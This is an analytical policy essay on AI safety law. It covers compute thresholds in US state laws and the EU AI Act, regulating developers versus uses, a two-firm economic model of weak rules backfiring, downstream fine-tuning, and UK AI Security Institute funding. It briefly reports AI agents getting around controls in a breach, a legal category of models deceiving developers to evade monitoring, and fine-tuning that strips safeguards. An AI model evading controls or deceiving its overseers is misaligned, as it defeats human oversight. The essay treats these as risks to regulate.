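These laws cost taxpayers little to administer. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes large developers share the whole cost of running the law, as Illinois does. In New York, each large developer must also file a statement of its owners and contacts every two years. The act exempts universities doing academic research. Its penalties for missing documents or unreported incidents apply only to large developers, so the start-up in the example could skip its short report without risking those fines.

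A safety law can cover a company without covering every serious incident there. All three states define a critical safety incident in nearly the same words, and the July breach of Hugging Face might not qualify. The harm was too small for most of the definition's categories. The only one left covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents certainly got around controls, but lawyers could dispute whether they did so by deception.

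### Two systems in the European Union

The EU AI Act has one set of rules for powerful models and another for sensitive uses. The first set covers general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Maldonado explains that a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) lists some of the criteria, including the model's size, its scores on standard tests and its number of users. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

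The rules on uses apply whatever the size of the model. They ban some systems, such as those that exploit the vulnerabilities of elderly or disabled people, and regulate others as "high-risk". *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) gives critical infrastructure and decisions about access to education as examples of regulated uses. A frontier model that helps a university choose its students could therefore fall under both sets of rules.

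The EU's model test is more flexible than the American one, but it requires staff to assess developers' rebuttals and look for dangerous models below the threshold. Caputo expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives an office with few staff a clear place to start.

### Counting the companies

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. That roughly agrees with Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure of five to ten frontier firms in the United States. But Brookings states that no current model comes near 10²⁶ operations, whereas Maldonado reports that xAI's Grok 3 passed that mark in February 2025. The estimate of companies looks sound, but the claim about models is unreliable.

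Maldonado cites a projection from the research organisation Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If each developer had five such models, that would mean six companies in 2027 and 40 in 2030. Only those of the 40 that met the revenue test would have to write a safety framework. The EU's lower threshold covers more models from the start, although some developers may rebut the presumption.

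A rule on uses can cover far more organisations. HB 1709, the Texas bill behind Ball and Ramakrishnan's job advertisement example, would have applied to companies that develop, distribute or use AI for decisions about jobs, loans, insurance, healthcare or education. It would have exempted small businesses that use AI for these decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that such bills would cover millions of harmless uses.

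### Reasoning, distillation and cheaper training

Legislators like thresholds based on training computation because they are easy to administer. Bullock and colleagues note that regulators can measure and verify computation, and developers can estimate it before training begins. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops on frontier regulation, add that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers, who cannot afford such training. However, computation is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for danger. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, no research shows that models become especially likely to cause a catastrophe at 10²⁶ operations.

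*Reasoning models* weaken the first of those links. They work through a problem at length before answering, and they often do better with more computing power for each answer. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024, along with a much smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

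The state laws deal with part of this problem by counting reinforcement learning, which developers use heavily to train reasoning models. The laws cover a model that takes 8 × 10²⁵ operations in its original training and 3 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning, because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. But the laws do not count the computation a model uses to answer questions, so a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train is not covered even if its owner runs it for a week on one question.

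This is a bigger problem for small models and for companies just behind the leaders than for the leaders. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected the most powerful models of the following few years to exceed any threshold that legislators set in 2025, whatever their design. Caputo worried that as returns from larger training runs fell, many more companies would be able to produce frontier models by other means. That would weaken the threshold more, because regulators could no longer rely on knowing who the leading developers are.

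Distillation leaves a wider gap. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and then uses its answers to train a small one with 2 × 10²⁴. The small model may have much of the large one's ability despite using a hundredth of the computation. The large model makes the developer a frontier developer, but the duty to publish a report applies to each new *frontier* model, and the small one probably doesn't qualify. If another company does the distilling, the state laws don't cover that company. New York's original wording might have covered it.

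Fine-tuning someone else's model raises a similar problem. California and New York define a frontier developer by the computation that the developer itself uses, so a company that removes the safeguards from an open-weight frontier model with a tiny amount of extra training appears to fall outside both laws. SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. The final version covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million, so it would also have missed a company that removed safeguards with so little training.

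As training becomes more efficient and chips become cheaper, a fixed computation threshold will miss some capable models and cover some unremarkable ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that the computation needed for a given capability halves every year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would need about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2029, well below the American threshold and just above the European one. The EU's lower threshold would therefore cover that capability for a little over three years. Meanwhile, as chips become cheaper, more companies can afford to use 10²⁶ operations to train models that are no longer remarkable.

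Successive drafts of SB 1047 tried to fix two problems with a fixed compute threshold. The version that the California Senate passed in May 2024 also covered models likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ operations, so it would have included efficient new models trained with less compute. The final version dropped that test and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, which would eventually have exempted models that were cheap to train. Bullock and colleagues point out that the cost requirement changed nothing in the short term, because training with 10²⁶ operations already cost more than $100 million.

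Maldonado would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write and regularly update a definition based on capabilities that matter for catastrophic risk. This would track the danger more closely, but someone would have to test each model to find out whether the law applied. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if finding a dangerous property brings a company under regulation, companies have a reason not to look for one. A definition based on general ability would weaken that incentive, because developers want to advertise general ability anyway.

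How quickly a coverage threshold can change depends on who controls it. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year from January 2027, but the Legislature has to adopt them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself. Bullock and colleagues note that a definition in a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to overturn in court than one written by an agency. The American definitions are therefore likely to be harder to weaken but to go out of date sooner.

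A developer near the threshold can also choose how to count its computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computation used to generate artificial training data, or the work lost when a run fails and the developer restarts it. If the successful run took 9 × 10²⁵ operations and a failed attempt took another 2 × 10²⁵, the law applies only if the failed attempt counts. Toner and Fist compare this to American banking, where institutions must report transactions above $10,000 and many customers split larger sums to avoid a report. They expect more of this behaviour when crossing the threshold brings stricter duties.

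### Regulating the developer as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these questions by regulating the company. Their sample rule covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion, an illustrative figure, on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. A regulator could check this spending in company accounts, and legislators can follow changes in a handful of companies more easily than changes in how those companies train models.

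They also argue that much of the danger is not a property of any single model. A foreign government might steal a valuable algorithm that a developer failed to guard, or someone the developer hired might sabotage its internal systems. A developer might own a capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it, and the serious risk might arise only when the two work together. It might also run hundreds of small models in parallel. A rule applied to one model at a time could miss all of these risks.

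American law already regulates some industries by product and others by firm. Regulators approve medicines one product at a time, because a drug that has left the factory does not usually become riskier when the manufacturer changes its procedures. Banks and insurers face rules on the whole firm, because an internal failure can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, because their services change constantly and one flaw can spread through everything the company runs.

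The approach would also simplify disclosure. Under SB 53, a developer must report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, so someone has to judge which changes are substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan would remove the need for that judgment by having the company report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it has found, and also before any decision likely to create one.

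The state laws require a framework that covers a company's internal governance and security as well as its models, but they apply only once the company trains a model above 10²⁶ operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe this kind of mix, with company-wide requirements and a model-based threshold, as a possible intermediate step. A developer that spent $5 billion on many models below the threshold would be exempt from SB 53 but covered by Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule.

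The sample rule's spending threshold also looks better than the states' revenue threshold. A laboratory that raises $5 billion from investors and sells nothing has no revenue, so it faces only the light duties, however dangerous its model. A revenue threshold also takes effect late when a firm grows quickly. A developer that earns $400 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027 does not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. A spending threshold can cover firms earlier because research spending starts before there is a product to sell, and the sample rule also counts planned spending.

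A company could try to stay under a spending limit by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already have tools against this, such as tests of common control in banking, and the state laws add up the revenue of all affiliates. Ball and Ramakrishnan think evasion would be obvious because there are so few plausible frontier companies. It might be harder to spot in a conglomerate that can count the same engineers as cloud computing or advertising staff.

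Their bigger concession is that entity-based regulation may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller companies behind the frontier. They say they have no very good answer for what should govern those companies, and they propose heavy public investment in making critical infrastructure more resilient. California's legislators made a similar admission in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

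### Regulating what people do with AI

A bank can use the same model to write a birthday message and to reject a mortgage. Only the second use needs a rule, but the model's training and its developer's finances are the same for both. This is the main argument for regulating uses. Such rules can also reach harms that frontier laws don't cover. Toner and Fist point out that algorithmic discrimination, disinformation and job losses do not mainly come from the most advanced systems. A simple scoring program can treat applicants unfairly even if training it took far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

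A rule on lending also still applies when the technology changes. It covers a reasoning model, a distilled model and a program from 2010 equally, so it avoids the problems with compute thresholds. The evidence is easier to obtain, because a lender knows whom it refused and an inspector can compare the refusals. Existing regulators can do much of the work. Caputo notes that frontier rules are often added on top of rules for particular sectors, which leaves bank or housing regulators to handle the fields they know. Maldonado reports that Colorado, Illinois and California already have laws or rules of this kind on discrimination or automated decisions.

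The cost, which falls on many more organisations and on the agencies that have to inspect them, depends heavily on how the legislature defines a decision. Suppose an employer's software scores 400 applicants and a recruiter reads the top 20. If the law covers only the final decision, the employer can say a person made it, even though the software eliminated 380 applicants. If the law covers every step that affects the outcome, as the Texas bill did, an employer who uses AI to help write the job description may need an impact assessment. A law could instead cover any step that removes someone from consideration, which would include the scoring but not the job description.

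Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection to the burden is therefore strongest against loosely drafted bills. They accept that assessments could be reasonable when a bank decides on loans or an insurer on health claims. It is harder to answer their point that some dangers arise during training, or in models that only the developer uses.

In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht makes a broader case against rules on products and uses. He argues, among other things, that the abilities that make a model a good tutor also make it helpful to criminals, and that product rules count the harm but not the benefit. But this is partly an argument for regulating uses, since a rule on use can allow the tutoring and forbid the crime. Such a rule fails because criminals will ignore it, which is a reason to have safeguards in the model as well.

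Leicht also argues that some harms come from the combined effect of many products. If smartphones damaged teenagers' mental health, no regulator could have discovered it by examining one phone or one app. The same could be true of AI companions. Regulators applying the frontier laws would not discover it either, because those laws define a catastrophe as a single incident. Under Leicht's preferred alternatives, such as developer transparency and control over computing power, regulators would still need some wider study of the public to notice such a harm.

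Most of these writers would accept some rules of both kinds. They disagree mainly over whether pursuing one makes the other less likely. Leicht thinks it does, because advocates have limited political capital, and he is willing to accept some scams and lost jobs in exchange for better rules on developers. Maldonado would keep the two kinds of law separate, each with its own purpose. Even if Leicht is right that political capital is limited, his conclusion depends on which kind of law gains and keeps public support, and he offers little evidence that rules on developers do better.

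### The veto of SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers of covered models to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sought damages if a developer's failure caused such a harm. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting.

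The release of o1-mini that month supports his point about size. But OpenAI also makes large models, so a law aimed at the company would have covered it regardless of o1-mini's size. His objection applies much more strongly to a small model from a small company, which neither a compute threshold nor a revenue threshold would cover. Still, a legislature that waited for a threshold with no such gaps would wait indefinitely and leave the largest developers without legal duties.

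The reply to his point about deployment is that some of the worst risks, such as the July breach, have no deployment setting. A frontier law also doesn't prevent a state from regulating hospitals, banks and power stations separately, but this answers his point only if the state does so. SB 53 doesn't protect residents from unfair hiring tools, though a resident who hears that California has an AI safety law may assume that it does.

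Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and takes no more account of where people deploy the models. Its revenue test protects small companies from the heavier duties but doesn't address small models that are dangerous. Both of his objections to SB 1047's coverage therefore apply to SB 53. The biggest change is that SB 53 mainly requires covered developers to publish and report, whereas SB 1047 would have exposed them to damages for failing to take reasonable care.

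A crude threshold does less harm when the duties are light. If SB 53 covers a harmless model by mistake, the developer writes an unnecessary report, and if it misses a dangerous one, the state loses some information. If the law instead required a licence before training, covering a harmless model could stop a useful product, and missing a dangerous one could allow its release without inspection. Developers would also have far more to gain from counting operations in ways that kept their models under the threshold. A legislature that wants to move from reports to licences would need a more accurate threshold than 10²⁶ operations.

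## How a duty on one firm changes the safety effort of another

Companies adjust to one another, so a duty on one can lead another to do less. The budget examples left this out by treating each unit of safety effort as an addition to what companies already do. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Benjamin Laufer of Cornell Tech imagines a food safety law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duty on large suppliers. The suppliers then have a reason to relax their own checks, because restaurants must inspect the food anyway. A developer of a general-purpose model might do the same if the law regulated only the companies that build products on the model.

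### A developer and a specialist

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with a mathematical model of two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model. A specialist adapts it for a particular market, such as medical software, and sells the finished product. Events happen in this order:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, for the finished product, or for both.
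2. The developer decides how safe to make its model.
3. The specialist sees the result and decides how much safety to add.
4. The two companies share the revenue.

Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing. The full version also lets them invest in performance, but the version with safety alone shows the mechanism more clearly. Call the safety of the developer's model *m* and the safety of the finished product *p*. If the companies split the revenue equally and every other quantity in the equations is 1, their profits are:

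developer: *p*/2 − *m*²

specialist: *p*/2 − (*p* − *m*)²

In the model, customers pay for safety, so revenue rises in proportion to the product's safety. Each company's costs rise with the square of its effort, so each extra unit of effort costs more than the last.

Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 of safety. It pays the full cost of its own effort but receives only half of the extra revenue, so adding more would lose it money. The developer faces the same calculation and also adds 0.25, bringing the product's safety to 0.50. Both companies would earn more if each contributed 0.50, but for the same reason neither will do so alone.

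### A minimum that lowers safety

Now suppose a rule requires the product to reach a safety level of 0.40, which it already exceeds. The developer can then cut its effort to zero, because the specialist must make up the difference or abandon the product. The specialist still earns a small profit at 0.40, so it brings the product up to that level and no further. The developer's profit rises slightly, and the product is a fifth less safe than with no rule.

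The table shows how the companies respond to this and other rules, with the revenue still split equally.

| Minimum safety level | Developer's effort | Specialist's effort | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Product 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Product 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
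| Product 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer's model 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.263 |
| Developer's model 0.10, product 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.215 | 0.103 |
| Developer's model 0.50, product 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With these numbers, a rule on the specialist alone lowers safety whenever the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.50. Below 0.375, the developer would lose more revenue by cutting its effort than it would save. At 0.50 or above, the rule can't lower safety, because the product has to be at least as safe as before. If the developer receives only 20% of the revenue, the harmful range shrinks to between 0.45 and 0.50, since the developer was already contributing less of the safety effort.

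Renegotiating their shares does not solve the problem for the companies when Laufer and colleagues set the minimum at 0.49 and let them choose the split that maximises their joint profit once they know the rule. The developer gets about 88% of the revenue and does half of the safety work, the specialist makes no profit, and the product's safety still reaches only 0.49.

A strict duty on the specialist raises safety. At a minimum of 1.00, the developer contributes just enough to keep the specialist from walking away and takes all the profit. In the model, the specialist stays in business on zero profit. A real start-up probably wouldn't, so in practice such a strict rule could drive small companies out.

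A duty on the developer alone never backfires in the model. The specialist adds 0.25 however safe the developer's AI is, so a minimum of 0.40 for the developer gives a final safety of 0.65. But the developer bears the cost and abandons the product if the minimum exceeds about 0.68, which limits final safety to about 0.93.

Duties on both companies can raise the product's safety to 1.00 and leave both better off than with no rule. Laufer and colleagues call such a rule a *commitment device* because each company can put more effort into safety knowing that the other must do so too. But regulating both companies doesn't guarantee a safer product. With minimums of 0.10 for the developer and 0.45 for the other company, the developer cuts its effort to 0.10 and the product is less safe than before.

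In this example, a regulator could prevent any backfire by holding the developer to 0.25, the level it would have chosen anyway. The California and Illinois laws resemble such a rule, because they make large developers follow their own safety frameworks. But those frameworks deal with catastrophic risk. If a hospital supplier had to check medical summaries, the frameworks wouldn't stop a developer from responding by spending less on the summaries' accuracy.

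### How general the result is

The backfire doesn't depend on the numbers in the table. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in the safety-only version with costs of this form, at least one weak minimum on the specialist lowers safety whenever both companies receive a share of the revenue. A minimum is weak if it is no higher than the safety the product would have reached without a rule.

When the companies also invest in performance, the result depends on how the two investments affect each other's cost. Suppose that investing *a* in performance and *s* in safety costs *a*² + *s*² + 2*kas*, and that customers pay equally for both. Each investment makes the other cheaper if *k* is negative and more expensive if *k* is positive. The theorem in Laufer and colleagues then requires *k* to be below 1 for both companies, which guarantees that both would choose some safety and some performance without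 a rule. If they would otherwise invest only in performance, their safety investment would start at zero and could not fall.

They also prove that minimums slightly above what each company would have done can raise safety and both companies' profits. The result requires a further condition that excludes some cases where safety and performance make each other much cheaper. In those cases, the market may already encourage enough joint investment, so a rule could raise safety without raising profits.

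These proofs show that harmful and helpful rules exist, but not how often a legislature would choose either. Laufer says in Fast Company Middle East that the model doesn't measure any existing law or show whether policymakers should use audits, liability or taxes. A legislator can't apply the example's 0.375 to a bill.

The theorems cover only one developer and one specialist, and this simplification matters for the division of safety effort. Laufer and colleagues illustrate a case with three specialists, in which the same minimum applies to all of them and safety falls in all three markets. But a developer that sells one model to a hundred industries has little reason to weaken it just because one industry has a new rule. Competition could also discourage developers from cutting safety effort, since a specialist could switch to a developer that left it less work. The paper leaves competition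 for later research.

The backfire is less relevant to catastrophic risk because it assumes that customers pay for safety. A hospital will pay for accurate summaries, but it gains little if the model also refuses to help someone build a weapon. If developers do little work on preventing such misuse for commercial reasons, they have little of it to cut in response to a weak rule on hospitals.

Another assumption may make rules on developers look more effective than they would be. In the economic model, each improvement in safety raises revenue by the same amount, however safe the product already is, so the specialist never reduces its effort when the developer does more. If customers valued each further improvement less, the specialist would add less to a safer AI model. With the same kind of costs, the product would still become safer, but by less than the developer's extra effort.

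The model might apply to Adam's Law. If a small company builds a companion chatbot on another company's AI model, the small company has the duty to refer children to a crisis service. The AI model's developer might then put less work into how it responds to messages about suicide. When OpenAI operates a chatbot on its own AI model, it is responsible for both the referrals and the responses, so it can't pass the work to another company. Lawsuits like the one Adam Raine's parents filed also give developers a reason to keep working on the problem.

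### What each company can see and repair

The two-company model treats safety as a single quantity that either company can supply, but in practice each can do work that the other can't. Laufer's example is software that summarises doctors' notes. The original developer handles training, general tests and built-in safeguards, while the software company handles clinical tests, human review and error monitoring. Suppose the software drops a drug allergy from a summary because one hospital uses an unusual abbreviation. The developer has no reason to test for that abbreviation, but the software company can find the fault by comparing summaries with the original notes. If the underlying AI model has a weakness from its training, however, the software company may see only an occasional strange answer and have no way to trace the cause.

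Adaptation can also make an AI system less safe, a possibility the two-company model rules out. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes research in which fine-tuning cheaply undid a model's safety training and left most of its abilities intact. A company can do this by accident, even with harmless, common training data. A duty to test the adapted model would therefore be useful even if the original developer had done everything right. It could also make up for some of any safety effort the developer withdrew in response to the duty.

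Adapters can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite a study of techniques for improving a finished model. Most of the techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A developer's tests before release can therefore understate what its model will do after an adapter has modified it.

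How much the developer can do about this depends on how it releases the model. If customers fine-tune the model through the developer's own service, the developer can inspect their training data and withdraw access from, for example, someone training it on material about chemical weapons. These checks can fail, as when researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's service so that it acted on harmful instructions. The developer can't make such checks on an open-weight model, but an adapter with full access to the parameters is better placed to find and repair any damage.

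Williams and colleagues conclude that rules on original developers should include duties to reduce the risks of later modification. The rules could require a developer to test how easily fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards, or to leave a margin of safety for changes that customers are likely to make. They recommend voluntary guidance at first for firms that adapt models, and legal duties for a small group of these firms if adaptation can still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

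Williams and colleagues are cautious about regulating every adapter, partly because there are so many. The Hugging Face platform reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of others. If every adapter had to produce a full safety assessment, there might not be enough qualified people to write or check them. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that verifiable cases of harm from modified models are surprisingly scarce, perhaps because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm. Their argument against regulating all adapters and Laufer's result, which is an argument against regulating only adapters, both support some duty on the original developer.

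### Joining two safety arguments

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Williams and colleagues suggest that an adapter could sometimes meet its duty by showing that its changes keep the model within the limits of the developer's safety case. For example, if the developer has tested a model for summarising text in English, a company that only changes the layout of the summaries might need just a page of evidence, while one that lets the model prescribe drugs would need a new argument.

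*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains why frontier developers' safety work is hard to combine with safety work on everyday uses. Developers mostly test what a model can do, whatever its eventual use, while traditional safety engineers start from a *hazard*, a situation that could cause harm in a particular place, and work back to its causes. For example, a humanoid robot needs limits on its force when it helps frail people in a care home, but in a factory the main protection may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance.

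Failure rates in engineering and AI are hard to compare. Engineers may aim for fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours or operations, while attempts to bypass an AI model's safeguards sometimes succeed in tens of percent of tests. Whether that success rate is acceptable depends on who can use the system and what other protections could keep a bad answer from leading to an injury.

McDermid and colleagues propose a safety case made of linked modules. Separate modules cover the general-purpose model and its safeguards, the version trained for a specific purpose, and the whole system, including human oversight. Another covers trade-offs between safety and other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. The developer would supply evidence about the general ways its model goes wrong, and whoever adapts the model would work out what each failure could mean in their own setting.

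A developer might report that its model becomes less reliable in conditions unlike its training data. A company using the model in self-driving cars would then ask whether a car trained on French roads would misread German signs, and whether the error could cause a crash. McDermid and colleagues say that connecting a model's general weaknesses to specific dangers still needs research, because the known weaknesses of general-purpose models are too broad to use directly in an engineering analysis.

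Combining the two companies' arguments can also reveal faults that neither company would find alone. A hospital supplier might use one AI model to write summaries and another to check them, and count the checker as independent protection. If both come from the same underlying model, or from similar training data, they may make the same mistake at the same time. The supplier may need the developers to tell it that the models share an origin.

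A company that adapts a model depends on information that the model's developer may prefer to keep private. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give certain information to the companies that build on them. Williams and colleagues suggest that adapters could also have to report safety incidents to the original developer. Without duties like these, each company could test its own part while nobody tested the combination. Contracts don't necessarily solve this problem, since some developers disclaim liability for what others do to their models. Courts can assign blame, but usually only after someone has suffered harm.

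Regulators face the same division. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a maritime agency, which can judge whether an AI system plans safe voyages but has neither the legal power nor the staff to investigate risks outside shipping. They propose that national AI regulators advise such agencies on the underlying models and deal with dangers that cross sectors, such as a fault that disabled the booking systems for every form of transport at once. The maritime agency would tell the national regulator about any problem that might affect other industries. This would let a small group of model specialists support many ordinary inspectors, but only if the inspectors had enough training to recognise when a fault came from the model.

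## How public institutes, philanthropies and companies divide safety money

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), already has model specialists who could support ordinary inspectors in this way. AISI is a research organisation, so it depends on companies' cooperation to test models before release. According to DSIT, AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, employs over 100 technical staff and has access agreements with the major frontier developers.

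In its research plans, DSIT (2025) gave the institute £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year and £60 million for each of the next four, to maintain its existing work. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, half of the £240 million planned for those four years, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the Treasury spreads the new money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute will have £100 million a year instead of £60 million.

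The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, also tests frontier models with the companies' agreement, and it too dropped "safety" from its name in 2025. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, instead enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most high-risk uses. Comparing its budget with the British institute's would therefore compare spending on enforcement with spending on research, and would omit much of what Europe spends on the safety of everyday uses.

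### What Britain counts as AI security

The £120 million was part of a package in the autumn Budget. *Budget Bytes*, published by the British technology trade association techUK, puts the package above £700 million, including £415 million for AI security.

| Programme | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing models, research and technical standards |
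| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Using AI to detect and track biological threats |
| Other biosecurity work | £65 million | Surveillance of diseases and medical countermeasures |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Using AI agents to improve cyber defences |
| Vulnerability centre | £70 million | Finding weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy |

Only 29% of this money goes to the institute that tests models. The other £295 million pays for defences that should help whichever model an attacker uses, including an open-weight one. The package therefore focuses on a few severe dangers, but not mainly on a few companies. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that the Budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents. If that is additional money, the share for work on models and their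 behaviour rises to about 35%.

Everyday harms get less money. None of the items techUK lists is specifically for deepfakes, unfair automated decisions or children's use of chatbots, though regulators may pay for such work out of their ordinary budgets. The closest item is £23 million for the AI Economics Institute. HM Treasury says it is responding to workers' concerns with £10 million a year of work on how AI will change jobs, but techUK lists the institute under economic growth. Whether any of this package counts as spending on a broad social risk therefore depends partly on how the institute is classified.

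### Dropping bias and keeping fraud

The British institute began in November 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. According to Computer Weekly, the government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

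Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, while DSIT (2025) called the change a "reset" in a press release. Both descriptions could be accurate if the institute had been doing little on bias anyway. But an institute that has ruled out a subject will find it harder to return to that subject later, when a biased model might be feeding into thousands of hiring tools. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned".

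AISI's *Our Research Agenda* prioritizes risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, risks that the most advanced AI makes much worse, and solutions that a government research body is best placed to deliver. The six resulting areas are cyberattacks, dangerous science, crime, autonomous systems, the manipulation of people, and *societal resilience*, which covers risks that emerge as AI spreads through the economy.

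Much of this work tests frontier models on behalf of ordinary people. For its research on crime, the institute and other parts of government wrote questions asking for help with offences, such as how to embezzle money from an employer without being caught. Researchers reworded the questions to make a larger set and put them to several models. Another AI model then graded each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The institute tells developers where their models failed to refuse, so that they can train the models to refuse before release, which may protect people from fraud even if they have never heard of the institute.

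AISI acknowledges that the tests had limits. They used only text, so they didn't cover cloned voices, and they gave each model a single request, whereas a criminal could keep rephrasing. They also measured whether a model would help, but not how much its help would add to what a criminal could find online. The institute planned to compare people using AI with people using only internet search, which would come closer to measuring the harm.

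AISI's grants for *systemic safety* reach further beyond the developers. Its *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* defines systemic safety as addressing the broader social risks of using AI, beyond the capabilities of individual models. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reports that the programme began with £4 million, which the government planned to raise to £8.5 million. AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 projects to protect systems such as hospitals, financial markets and transport, with up to £200,000 for each.

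AISI announced that its Alignment Project had £27 million and 60 projects by February 2026. *Alignment* research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. The project's funding is more than three times the planned size of the systemic programme, but it includes money from partners, so the ratio overstates how strongly the government prefers alignment. The systemic programme began before the institute changed its name, and the Alignment Project grew afterwards, which fits a shift towards the models themselves.

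Even these labels overlap. The institute also runs a £5 million Challenge Fund for research on both preventing misuse of AI and protecting critical systems from failure, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Someone calculating the share that goes to "broad" work could include the whole fund or leave it out.

### What a grant adds

Philanthropies face the same classification problem. They might divide their grants into technical research, governance, advocacy and public resilience, but some grants fit more than one category. A grant to test whether a model can help make a pathogen could count as technical research or governance, and a grant to a lawyer who drafts a bill and explains it to legislators could count as governance or advocacy. Two foundations may therefore support the same mix of work even if one reports 20% for governance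 and the other reports 40%.

The harder question for a philanthropy is what would have happened without its money. A philanthropy might pay a research group $10 million to find ways around a model's safeguards when the model's developer would otherwise have spent $6 million on the same work. If the developer then spends its $6 million on products, the grant adds only $4 million of safety effort. If the developer moves that money to other safety work, the grant adds the full $10 million. The problem is worse when the law already requires developers to fund the work. In Illinois, for example, large developers must pay for their own audits from 2028, so a donor who paid the auditors would mainly be saving money for some of the richest companies in the world.

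Grants are more valuable for research that companies have little reason to fund. A developer gains commercially from a reliable model but gains little from a study of how its rivals' open-weight models spread. It also has little reason to fund research that might justify regulating it more strictly.

Sharing safety work also matters. When Irregular repaired its test environments after the 2026 breaches, several developers became safer at once. The British institute publishes Inspect, its software for testing models, for anyone to use. A foundation can make publication a condition of a grant, whereas a developer that pays for the same research may keep the results to itself. If the research would help attackers, such as by revealing a reliable way to get instructions for a weapon out of a model, the foundation should probably ask the researchers to tell every affected developer privately instead.

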